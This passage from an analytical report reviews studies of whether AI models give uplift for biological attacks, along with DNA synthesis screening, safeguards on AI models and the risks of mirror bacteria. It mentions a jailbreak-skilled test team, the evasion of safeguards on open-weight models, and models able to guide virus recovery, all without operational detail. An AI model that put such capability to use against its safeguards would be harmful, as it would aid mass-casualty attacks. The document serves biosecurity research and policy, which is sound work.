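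Plans written with only the internet averaged 3.52, and those written with a model averaged 3.30. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have improved plans by up to roughly 0.8 points without the study detecting it. None of the plans reached the scale's satisfactory range.

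Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had access to a model. Two extra teams that knew little about biology or AI scored only 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model. Another extra team, skilled at getting models to ignore their safeguards, earned the top score of 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute that score to the team's careful reading of scientific papers, not to the model. The team's plan also didn't go through the group review, which lowered other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

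One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to the internet. The study tested models from the summer of 2023 with their safeguards on, and those safeguards may have hidden some of what the models could do.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger planning study, which tested an unreleased model. The researchers, most of whom worked for Amazon, recruited 527 people to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, about 140 of them in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some participants planned with the internet alone, some planned with the model, and others planned without the model and then revised their plans with its help. The specialists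 who scored the plans did not know which involved AI.

The study found uplift large enough to meet its standard only for radiological attacks, and it found the least uplift in biology. Specialists still rated the instructions expert-level in 19% of the model-assisted biology work, but good instructions did not reliably lead to better plans.

The standard was demanding, however. An improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. On a likelihood scale from 0 to 100%, that meant ten percentage points, so a model that tripled an attack's estimated chance of mass casualties from 3% to 9% would not have met it.

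### Novices at a computer

People with AI did far better in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly from SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI. The researchers gave biology novices eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science or engineering backgrounds answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked either with AI or without it, and most were limited to a single longer task.

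With AI, novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The headline result describes them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of accuracy.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. They also said they were more confident, though both groups overestimated how often they were right. Almost 90% of those with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

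On most tests, the best model did better alone than novices did with its help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some participants trusted the models too little or didn't know how to get the best answers from them. On one long virology task, AI made no significant difference. All participants in that task had received the key scientific paper, so those with AI had no advantage in finding it.

The study has clear weaknesses. Ten people, most of them paid staff, answered the written tests, and everyone knew when they had AI. These problems might distort the size of the effect, but they probably do not explain a fivefold gap in virology.

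### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their automatic misuse filters switched off.

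Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. They received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which participants had access to AI. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks.

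| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Kept cells growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Kept cells growing, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure but better at growing cells, a skill that is supposed to depend on practice. The difference in growing cells was not quite statistically significant among all participants. It was significant among those who attended regularly, but this comparison is weaker because it excludes some participants after they were randomly assigned.

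Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The team chose the combined analysis after finding that completion rates were low, so it suggests a modest benefit but does not confirm one.

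OpenAI's o3 was available in both this trial and the computer study. On its own, it scored 43.8% on the virology test, while novices who could use it and other models scored 27.7%. In the laboratory, access to models did not clearly help novices complete more work. Much of a model's ability seems to be lost when a beginner has to ask the questions and then do the work by hand.

Participants' experience fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching. Models often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, and 40% of participants with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it helped less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

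### What the laboratory trial could have missed

The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, but this difference is very uncertain because only nine people in total finished the core tasks. A 95% interval calculated from the counts runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI raising the rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

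The researchers had expected the tasks to be much easier. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and needed about 75 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect.

| If AI really… | Completion would rise from 6.6% to… | Chance the trial would detect it |
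|---|---|---|
| doubled the odds of success | 12.3% | 36% |
| tripled the odds of success | 17.4% | 73% |

The trial would therefore have missed a doubling about two times in three and a tripling about one time in four. A 90% chance of detecting a doubling would have required roughly 440 people in each group, by the method the researchers used to plan the trial.

The trial is therefore better at confirming danger than at ruling it out. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to have no effect or to triple the odds of success. A significant result would have raised their belief in the tripling to about 94%. A nonsignificant result lowers it to about 22%, which is still a serious possibility. If the alternative to no effect were a doubling, their belief in it would fall only to about 40%. Because the group with AI did slightly worse, the 22% and 40% figures should be somewhat lower, but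 not close to zero.

The trial also left out parts of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. Someone who finished the tasks would not necessarily have been able to make a dangerous virus. A real attacker, however, might have more than eight weeks, better models and more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

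### Who paid for the tests

| Test | Comparison group | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom exercise, 2023 | None | Unclear; two authors worked for SecureBio |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Internet only | Unclear; RAND had biosecurity money from Open Philanthropy |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | Expert virologists | The AI Safety Fund supported its development |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Internet only, plus experts on some tests | Acknowledgements name no outside funder |
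| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Internet only | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Internet only | Apparently Amazon, whose staff led the study |

Staff from SecureBio or RAND, both of which Open Philanthropy had supported, worked on four of the six tests. The two groups could spend some of that money largely as they chose, so it is hard to say how much of any test the program paid for. Even when the program did not pay for a test, the funder could have an interest in the result. The Frontier Model Forum's members are AI companies, which would generally benefit from reassuring findings.

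The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication of the laboratory trial. They advised on the design but had no authority over it. Registering the trial in advance also made it harder to hide an unwelcome result or change the main measure without anyone noticing.

### The 2023 criticism and the replies

In 2023 a blogger on the forum LessWrong argued that the case for restricting open models because of biological risk rested on almost no evidence. The post, *Propaganda or Science*, examined a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. The blogger followed all the citations on biological weapons they could find.

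Some of the citations led to statements by AI companies, which gave conclusions without the underlying data. One led to an overview that called the risks largely speculative. The only relevant experiment among them was the MIT classroom exercise, which other policy papers also cited. It had no comparison group using the internet alone. Neither did a newer paper by researchers connected with SecureBio, in which participants tried to get dangerous information from an open model.

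The blogger proposed that such research should at least show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon.

The blogger also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded much of the chain of citations. By the blogger's count, it had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, whose report cited the MIT exercise. The blogger suggested that Open Philanthropy had either sincerely wanted to know the answer and paid for badly designed experiments by mistake, or had got what it wanted, which was research good enough for a footnote in a policy paper.

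Several of the people involved replied, including one of the newer SecureBio paper's authors. That author agreed that an internet-only group would have made the study more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The author also accepted that the paper did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk, but stood by the warning about future models, arguing that a model's value comes more from acting as a cheap expert tutor than from repeating facts.

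A co-author of the policy paper accepted some of the criticism of the biological evidence and of how strongly the paper made its case. Readers also pointed out a footnote in which its authors declined to claim that existing models were already too risky. The blogger admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but objected that the paper used predictions about the future to justify acting soon.

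Another SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded the job, said the field often withholds evidence that could help an attacker. The blogger accepted that this was a problem but thought that anyone who wants laws based on secret evidence must be especially careful with the evidence they do show. That demand is reasonable, because the need to withhold dangerous details doesn't explain why a paper lacks a comparison group.

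There is evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy was paying for a particular conclusion. One commenter at an organisation it funded said they had almost never known it to request particular work. Others observed that it had also funded people who doubted the danger. It had funded the institute of a researcher who thought that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon.

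RAND's exercise and all three of the 2026 studies included people who had only the internet, which addressed the main methodological complaint about earlier research. The results also differed, so it's no longer fair to suggest that this kind of research always reaches an alarming conclusion.

Researchers only partly understand what stops attackers. The laboratory trial supports the view that a lack of information is not the only obstacle, because beginners with good AI models still rarely finished the core tasks. But the trial did not test how hard it is to obtain materials or measure how much each obstacle matters.

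The group of researchers also remains small. The laboratory trial had other funders, but people from SecureBio and RAND helped design and run it. The Virology Capabilities Test's lead author sat on the three-person committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions. The committee members did not know which participants had AI, which limits the scope for bias. Still, the result would be more convincing if people outside this group replicated it.

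### Newer models, AI agents and experts

AI developers report some biology tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. These reports are hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues write that researchers who checked them against STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests, found none that met all its criteria.

Anthropic has run its own trials with novices. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter protections in 2025. They also note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants. A trial that small can't establish a danger with much confidence, but a company may sensibly act on its results if a false alarm would do far less harm than a missed threat.

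Newer models can give better advice than the ones in the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from made-to-order DNA. This makes the mistakes that models made in 2025 less reassuring. The evidence doesn't show how many beginners could follow the guidance, and finding out would require repeating the laboratory trial with current models.

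Most of these studies tested a person asking a chatbot for help, which leaves another gap in the evidence, about AI agents. An agent can choose specialised biological software, run it, interpret the output and try again. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that such combinations of model and software may have abilities that testing each separately would miss. It cites early tests in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools. If agents do more of the work, beginners' difficulty in asking good questions will matter less. Lack of manual skill would remain an obstacle unless an attacker could also use an automated laboratory.

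Almost all the studies with human participants test whether AI helps beginners. The test on experts that Coefficient Giving suggested would address a danger the Forum treats as separate, that AI could let skilled people do things nobody can do now.

A test with experts is much harder to run than one with novices. Researchers cannot ethically let anyone make a dangerous new pathogen, so they need a harmless task that closely resembles the real one. The task must also be hard enough that experts often fail without AI, or a model could not improve their results. Participants are also hard to find. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to recruit 527, most of whom needed only one relevant college course to qualify. Far fewer people have the training for a trial with experts.

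## Safeguards for DNA synthesis, AI models and mirror life

A person who wanted to make a dangerous pathogen would need knowledge, materials and practical skill. Blocking any one of these can stop the project. Skill is hard for a donor to influence because people learn it in ordinary laboratories. The program has instead worked on materials, especially made-to-order DNA, and more recently on the knowledge that AI models supply.

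Several weak safeguards can together stop most attempts. If three independent safeguards each stopped half of all attempts, only one in eight would get through. Real safeguards are not fully independent, because a group that can defeat one is probably better than average at defeating the next.

Mirror bacteria require a different kind of prevention because DNA suppliers and AI companies would have little reason to turn away the people most likely to create them, who are skilled scientists with good intentions.

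### How synthesis screening works

Staff at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, made the case for screening DNA orders in IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). With research partners, they assessed more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, and only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length pieces. Unlike an order for pipettes, an order for DNA shows what the DNA encodes as well as who wants it.

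Staff at a careful supplier first check where the customer works, what they have published and whether they appear on a sanctions list. Software then compares the requested sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

If the software finds a match, a trained person reviews the order, because the sequence alone does not show how the customer will use it. A vaccine laboratory may need the same piece of a virus that an attacker would want. The reviewer can ask about the project and then approve the order, refuse it or report it. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises US health department guidance that recommends verifying every recipient of a flagged sequence and keeping records of each transfer.

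Checking the sequence is cheap, and free software exists for it, but checking the customer costs more. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so human review would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and AI-assisted review less than 2%.

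Suppliers also use different databases, because no government has specified in enough detail which sequences they should flag. A voluntary consortium of suppliers, software developers and scientists has begun to fill this gap by sorting more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

### Grants for screening and the creation of IBBIS

The program's clearest grant for screening technology was $890,000 over three years to the MIT Media Lab, where Esvelt's group is based. According to Open Philanthropy, it supported research on ways to screen DNA orders securely, both there and at three other institutions in the United States, Denmark and Israel. Security matters because customers want to keep their designs secret, and a complete public list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. Another grant, of $50,400, made a set of journal articles on the subject free to read, according to Open Philanthropy's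 *Mary Ann Liebert Inc Open Source Biosafety Articles*.

These two grants total about $940,000. The program may have had more influence through NTI, whose $7.8 million grant in 2023 was partly for gene synthesis safeguards. NTI had been working with the World Economic Forum on the Common Mechanism, a shared screening tool. NTI worried that as DNA became cheaper, the fixed cost of screening would become a greater burden on companies that did it voluntarily. An affordable tool could make those companies more likely to keep screening and others more likely to start.

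NTI then set up a separate organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which launched in Geneva in 2024 and took over the tool. A body outside the United States, with no other cause to promote, may more easily win over companies and governments in countries that distrust American security policy. Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* records a $3 million grant to help launch IBBIS. It is unclear how much of the program's NTI money went toward IBBIS.

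The same people keep appearing in this work. Piers Millett, the first head of IBBIS, had co-written the 2017 paper on cost-effective biosecurity with Snyder-Beattie. Tessa Alexanian spent several years building the IBBIS screening tool, then moved to Sentinel Bio in November 2026 to run its DNA security program. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

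### How much partial screening helps

Estimates of how widely suppliers screen differ depending on whether they measure market share or count suppliers. NTI estimated that members of an industry consortium, which screen voluntarily, held about 80% of the market. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both can be true if the largest companies screen and most small ones do not. The number of suppliers matters more for security, because an attacker needs only one that does not screen.

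Suppliers have little commercial reason to screen. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and a company that screens bears costs its competitors avoid. In tests where researchers placed suspicious orders, some suppliers did not screen adequately, including some that said they screened. Critics disputed the methods of a 2025 test, but IFP reports that unpublished studies support its general conclusion.

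Sentinel's staff want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In their model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and the benefits grow quickly only after about half of suppliers screen.

Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and each of those catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. A single dangerous order to a randomly chosen supplier would still succeed 28% of the time. Screening at that level would be much more useful if a failed attempt led to an investigation, or if fear of an investigation deterred people from trying.

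Sentinel's staff compare this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities where it was introduced, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. The comparison supports the idea of deterrence but fits poorly with the claim that low coverage of DNA suppliers achieves almost nothing. Unlike a car thief, who has to succeed repeatedly to make a living, an attacker might need to succeed only once.

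Advances in technology could also make screening less useful. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new laboratory techniques have made the usual screening of gene-length DNA insufficient by itself, and that AI agents may expose weaknesses in other screening methods. They expect better software and rules to help, but say that Sentinel, which has promoted screening for years, would give it a lower priority if it stopped working well.

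### Rules in the United States, the EU and the UK

American policy on nucleic acid screening developed mostly in response to events, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Scientists built the poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and within a few years private groups had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily. In April 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). But suppliers only had to declare that they screened. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

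The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening systems. Suppliers must check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved system has authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions.

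Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding, and a later president could change it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the job. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital readiness.

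The policy is also in tension with Sentinel's strategy. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, which buyers need in order to comply. Sentinel's staff had opposed such lists on the grounds that deterrence works better when outsiders do not know which suppliers screen orders. A law requiring every supplier to screen would largely remove this problem.

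Congress is considering the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require gene synthesis screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants the sponsors of bipartisan House and Senate bills to combine them and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

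| Place | Latest known position on screening |
|---|---|
| United States, federally funded buyers | Mandatory under the November 2026 policy, fully in force from October 2027 |
| United States, other buyers | Voluntary; bills before Congress would make it mandatory |
| European Union | Part of the proposed Biotech Act as of June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024; the government has named mandatory screening a priority |
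| New Zealand | Bill introduced by June 2026 |

American rules can affect suppliers elsewhere. IFP describes a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins center, notes that suppliers abroad may adopt screening to meet requirements for selling to the American market, rather than as a result of international diplomacy.

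China is harder to reach this way, but it matters most because it has about 33% of gene-length suppliers, compared with 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Full compliance in the United States and the EU would therefore cover only 36% of suppliers, well below the level needed for large benefits in Sentinel's model. Adding China would raise coverage to 69%, so reaching 80% would also require mandates or voluntary screening in other countries.

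### Safeguards on AI models

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can restrict what the model tells people about biology. In its 2026 call, Coefficient Giving asked for work on several such safeguards and listed projects its biosecurity program might fund. Its AI safety budget had already supported some research of this kind.

Misuse classifiers are programs that scan conversations for signs that someone wants to cause harm. They are hard to design because attackers are rare. Suppose that one biology conversation in a million is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would probably catch the attacker but also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Many of the people it interrupted would be scientists, since their legitimate questions most resemble dangerous ones.

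A company can reduce this problem with tiered access, offering its most sensitive capabilities only to people whose identity and work it has checked. If verified scientists caused 90% of the false alarms in the example, exempting them would leave about 100. Sentinel is supporting a system that would let researchers prove their credentials once and use them with both AI companies and DNA suppliers. But such a system could exclude competent people who work outside established institutions, and its credentials would be valuable to steal or misuse.

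AI companies test their own safeguards, but they also have an interest in launching products on time. Coefficient Giving therefore suggested an independent organisation that would regularly test whether a well-resourced group could get past leading AI companies' protections, including their customer checks. Such red-teaming differs from a capability evaluation because it measures whether a company can stop the wrong people from using a model's abilities.

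AI agents complicate these safeguards because a monitor that checks one question and answer at a time can miss the purpose of an agent's whole task. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separate monitoring for agents, along with logging and human review of higher-risk work. It also cites experiments suggesting that protections built into individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough on their own.

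Safeguarding AI models with openly released weights remains an unsolved problem. Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that later training may partly restore the missing abilities. Coefficient Giving asked whether safeguards could make biological weapons abilities harder to unlock, or to copy into another model, than other restricted abilities. It also asked whether particular biological datasets are bottlenecks. If they are, controlling access to a few datasets could limit even open models, but if developers can make up for the missing data with larger models and more computing power, these controls will only delay the development of dangerous abilities.

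Most safeguards on leading AI models remain voluntary in the United States. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that company policies differ too much and could weaken under competition. It proposes that the government set safety goals and license private auditors to enforce them. Philanthropy can pay for better classifiers and independent tests but cannot require companies to use them.

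### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly, but no one has made a mirror cell.

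In a December 2024 article in *Science*, 38 scientists warned against creating a mirror cell. They also published a supporting technical report of about 300 pages. The group included Nobel laureates and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had been working toward a mirror cell herself.

The immune system detects many bacteria by the shape of their molecules and destroys them with enzymes that fit those shapes. The concern about mirror bacteria is that both processes might fail against them. Viruses that infect bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria, would probably fail to control them too. If mirror bacteria could find enough food, they might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. Once established, they would be hard to remove.

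The scientists thought that creating mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require major investment. They recommended that nobody try to make them unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support such attempts. They did not want to stop research on mirror molecules in general.

Two of the 38 authors, Tom Inglesby and Kevin Esvelt, worked at institutions that had received large grants from the program. Coefficient Giving also says it has supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, but doesn't give an amount. The fund works with scientists around the world to coordinate a response to the danger of mirror life. This funding does not show how much the program contributed to the original analysis. Many of the other authors had built their careers in synthetic biology and had reason to oppose restrictions on the field, which makes their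 warning more credible.

Scientists disagree about how soon anyone could make a mirror bacterium. It would need mirror versions of an enormous number of parts, all working together, and as of 2024 nobody had built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from nonliving components. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in Nature in 2025 that mirror life was still far off and that fear of it should not halt work on mirror molecules.

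The severity is also uncertain. A mirror bacterium might grow slowly or die out because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. It would also lack the specialised tools that many disease-causing bacteria use to invade the body, and some immune defences might still work against it. The scientists who issued the warning considered these limits, but argued that some nutrients have no handedness and that even a slow-growing bacterium could be deadly if the body could not clear it.

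Researchers cannot test this directly without creating the organism they are trying to avoid. They can study how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but that gives only indirect evidence about a living cell. The case for restraint does not require proof that disaster is likely, because a mistake could be permanent and a ban on creating mirror cells would give up little. Chemists can pursue many of the expected medical benefits without mirror cells.

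Deciding which mirror-life research to restrict is harder. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, could make mirror drugs more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. A rule that covers only complete organisms might come too late, but extending it to every useful component would restrict much more legitimate chemistry.

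The risk of mirror life comes mainly from chemistry and synthetic biology rather than AI. Scientists could create it in the course of openly funded research without help from a chatbot, so AI models that refuse dangerous requests from the public would do little to prevent it. AI could still speed this up by designing mirror proteins or automating experiments, so the 2024 estimate of at least a decade may prove too long. For now the most direct safeguards are agreements among scientists, funders and governments. Coefficient Giving invited proposals for international talks, policy frameworks and better public communication about mirror life.

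### The cost to useful research

Many scientists worry that biosecurity rules will slow useful work. Even some supporters of tighter regulation made this complaint about a separate US policy on risky pathogen research, issued in 2026, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). They feared that vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would support. Esvelt supports the new DNA policy but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers, 王 reports.

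The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed a letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory DNA screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA makers that already screen would benefit from a rule that imposed the same costs on their competitors. The AI executives were asking for rules on another industry, so their signatures are weaker evidence that they would accept equally strict rules on their own models.

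An analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which IFP cites, found that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent and a net benefit of £150 million a year. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. Most of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so the result depends on how often screening would prevent one, which nobody can measure. Open Philanthropy had funded the Centre and RAND Europe's parent organisation, RAND.

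Controls are easiest to justify when they are narrow. Of the roughly 1,400 viruses, bacteria and fungi known to cause human disease, only a small fraction threaten public health or national security, so screening can leave most biological research unrestricted. A ban on mirror organisms would likewise affect very few laboratories. The Belfer Center accepts that overreaching rules could slow biomedical research, but it also recommends a federal license for sensitive laboratory equipment, with approval before each purchase and a register of owners. That would burden many more scientists, and Sentinel reviewed more than 200 possible controls and found no ordinary laboratory supply as promising to control as DNA.

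## Defences if prevention fails: from vaccines to respirators and clean air

DNA screening and AI safeguards can lower the chance of a catastrophe, but neither can rule one out. Open Philanthropy therefore also funded defences that would limit the damage once a dangerous pathogen was spreading. In 2019 its largest funding of this kind went to a medical test. By October 2025 Snyder-Beattie was prioritising physical barriers, especially reusable masks and cleaner indoor air, because they work even if no one knows in advance which pathogen is coming.

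The calculations supporting the use of masks are fairly strong, provided people wear them properly. Plans for protecting people from contaminated outdoor air are much less developed.

### Bets on tests, vaccines and drugs

Sherlock Biosciences, a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, used the gene-editing technology CRISPR to recognise genetic sequences. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended granting it up to $17.5 million over five years to develop a quick, cheap test that could identify any human virus in a patient's sample. Open Philanthropy also invested in the company. Although pandemic preparedness was one of the grant's purposes, Open Philanthropy's *Sherlock Biosciences* (2019) lists it under scientific research, so it should not count as spending by the biosecurity program.

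The two program officers responsible explained their reasons in an interview, *Explaining Our Bet on Sherlock Biosciences’ Innovations in Viral Diagnostics* (Youngs and Somerville, 2019). In 2015 a traveller returned to Seoul with MERS, a severe respiratory disease, and doctors took two weeks to identify it. More than 30 people died, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000. A test that gave an answer within an hour might have let the hospital isolate the traveller at once.

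Companies had little reason to develop such a test on their own. Of 14 Ebola tests approved during one epidemic, only two were still available in the next, because the market was too small. The grant therefore committed Sherlock to work on virus tests, with a budget and milestones, while the investment supported the company as a whole. Somerville expected some of these investments to fail and thought a perfect record would mean staff were being too cautious.

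Sherlock Biosciences says that in 2020 it obtained the first US authorisation for any use of CRISPR, for a COVID-19 test. It also announced that Open Philanthropy had advanced it $7.5 million that May to develop a COVID-19 test for use at home. Some or all of that money may have been an early payment from the 2019 grant. Open Philanthropy also invested $2 million in another company, Binx, to run Sherlock's COVID-19 test on Binx's machines.

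The grant did not lead to a universal virus test. OraSure bought Sherlock in December 2024, and Sherlock's first molecular self-test was for chlamydia and gonorrhoea (OraSure Technologies, 2024). Tests for those infections have a steady market, unlike a test for the next unknown virus. The grant helped build a useful company but did not solve the commercial problem that Youngs and Somerville had described.

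Open Philanthropy also backed two vaccine companies. Icosavax, in Seattle, used computers to design protein particles that display pieces of a virus to the immune system. Its COVID-19 vaccine did poorly in an early trial, but AstraZeneca bought the company in 2024 for up to about $1.1 billion because of its work on other respiratory viruses. The founders of the second company, Alvea, set out in late 2021 to make an Omicron vaccine that would not need a freezer. They started a human trial within about six months, which is very fast for a new company, but closed Alvea in 2023 without bringing a vaccine to market.

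Several smaller grants went toward antiviral drugs and related research.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven, Belgium | $3,550,000 | Drugs that stop influenza from copying itself |
| Exscientia | $2,300,000 | Drugs that imitate interferon lambda, part of the body's general defence against viruses |
| Eradivir | $1,000,000 | An influenza drug |
| CSIRO, Australia's national research agency | $778,886 | Research on henipaviruses, the group that includes Nipah virus |
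| University of Utah | $427,900 | Drugs against henipaviruses |

These grants total about $8.1 million. Only the Exscientia project aimed at a defence that might work against many unrelated viruses. The grant listings don't include results, and drugs often take a decade or more to reach patients, so most of these grants are hard to judge.

### Why a cure for each pathogen is not enough

In 2019 Youngs and Somerville described pandemic preparation as three tasks: detecting the disease early, then trying to stop it with drugs and with vaccines. One way to prepare is to list the types of pathogen that could cause a pandemic, rank them by danger and develop a countermeasure for each. Snyder-Beattie thinks this is a good approach to natural outbreaks, but he argued in *The Four Pillars*, an October 2025 post, that it would fail against a determined attacker.

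His first reason is that nobody can be sure the list is complete. Until recently, most such lists would have left out mirror bacteria. The second is that an attacker can change a listed pathogen so that the prepared treatment no longer works. Soviet scientists, for example, developed a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 kinds of antibiotics.

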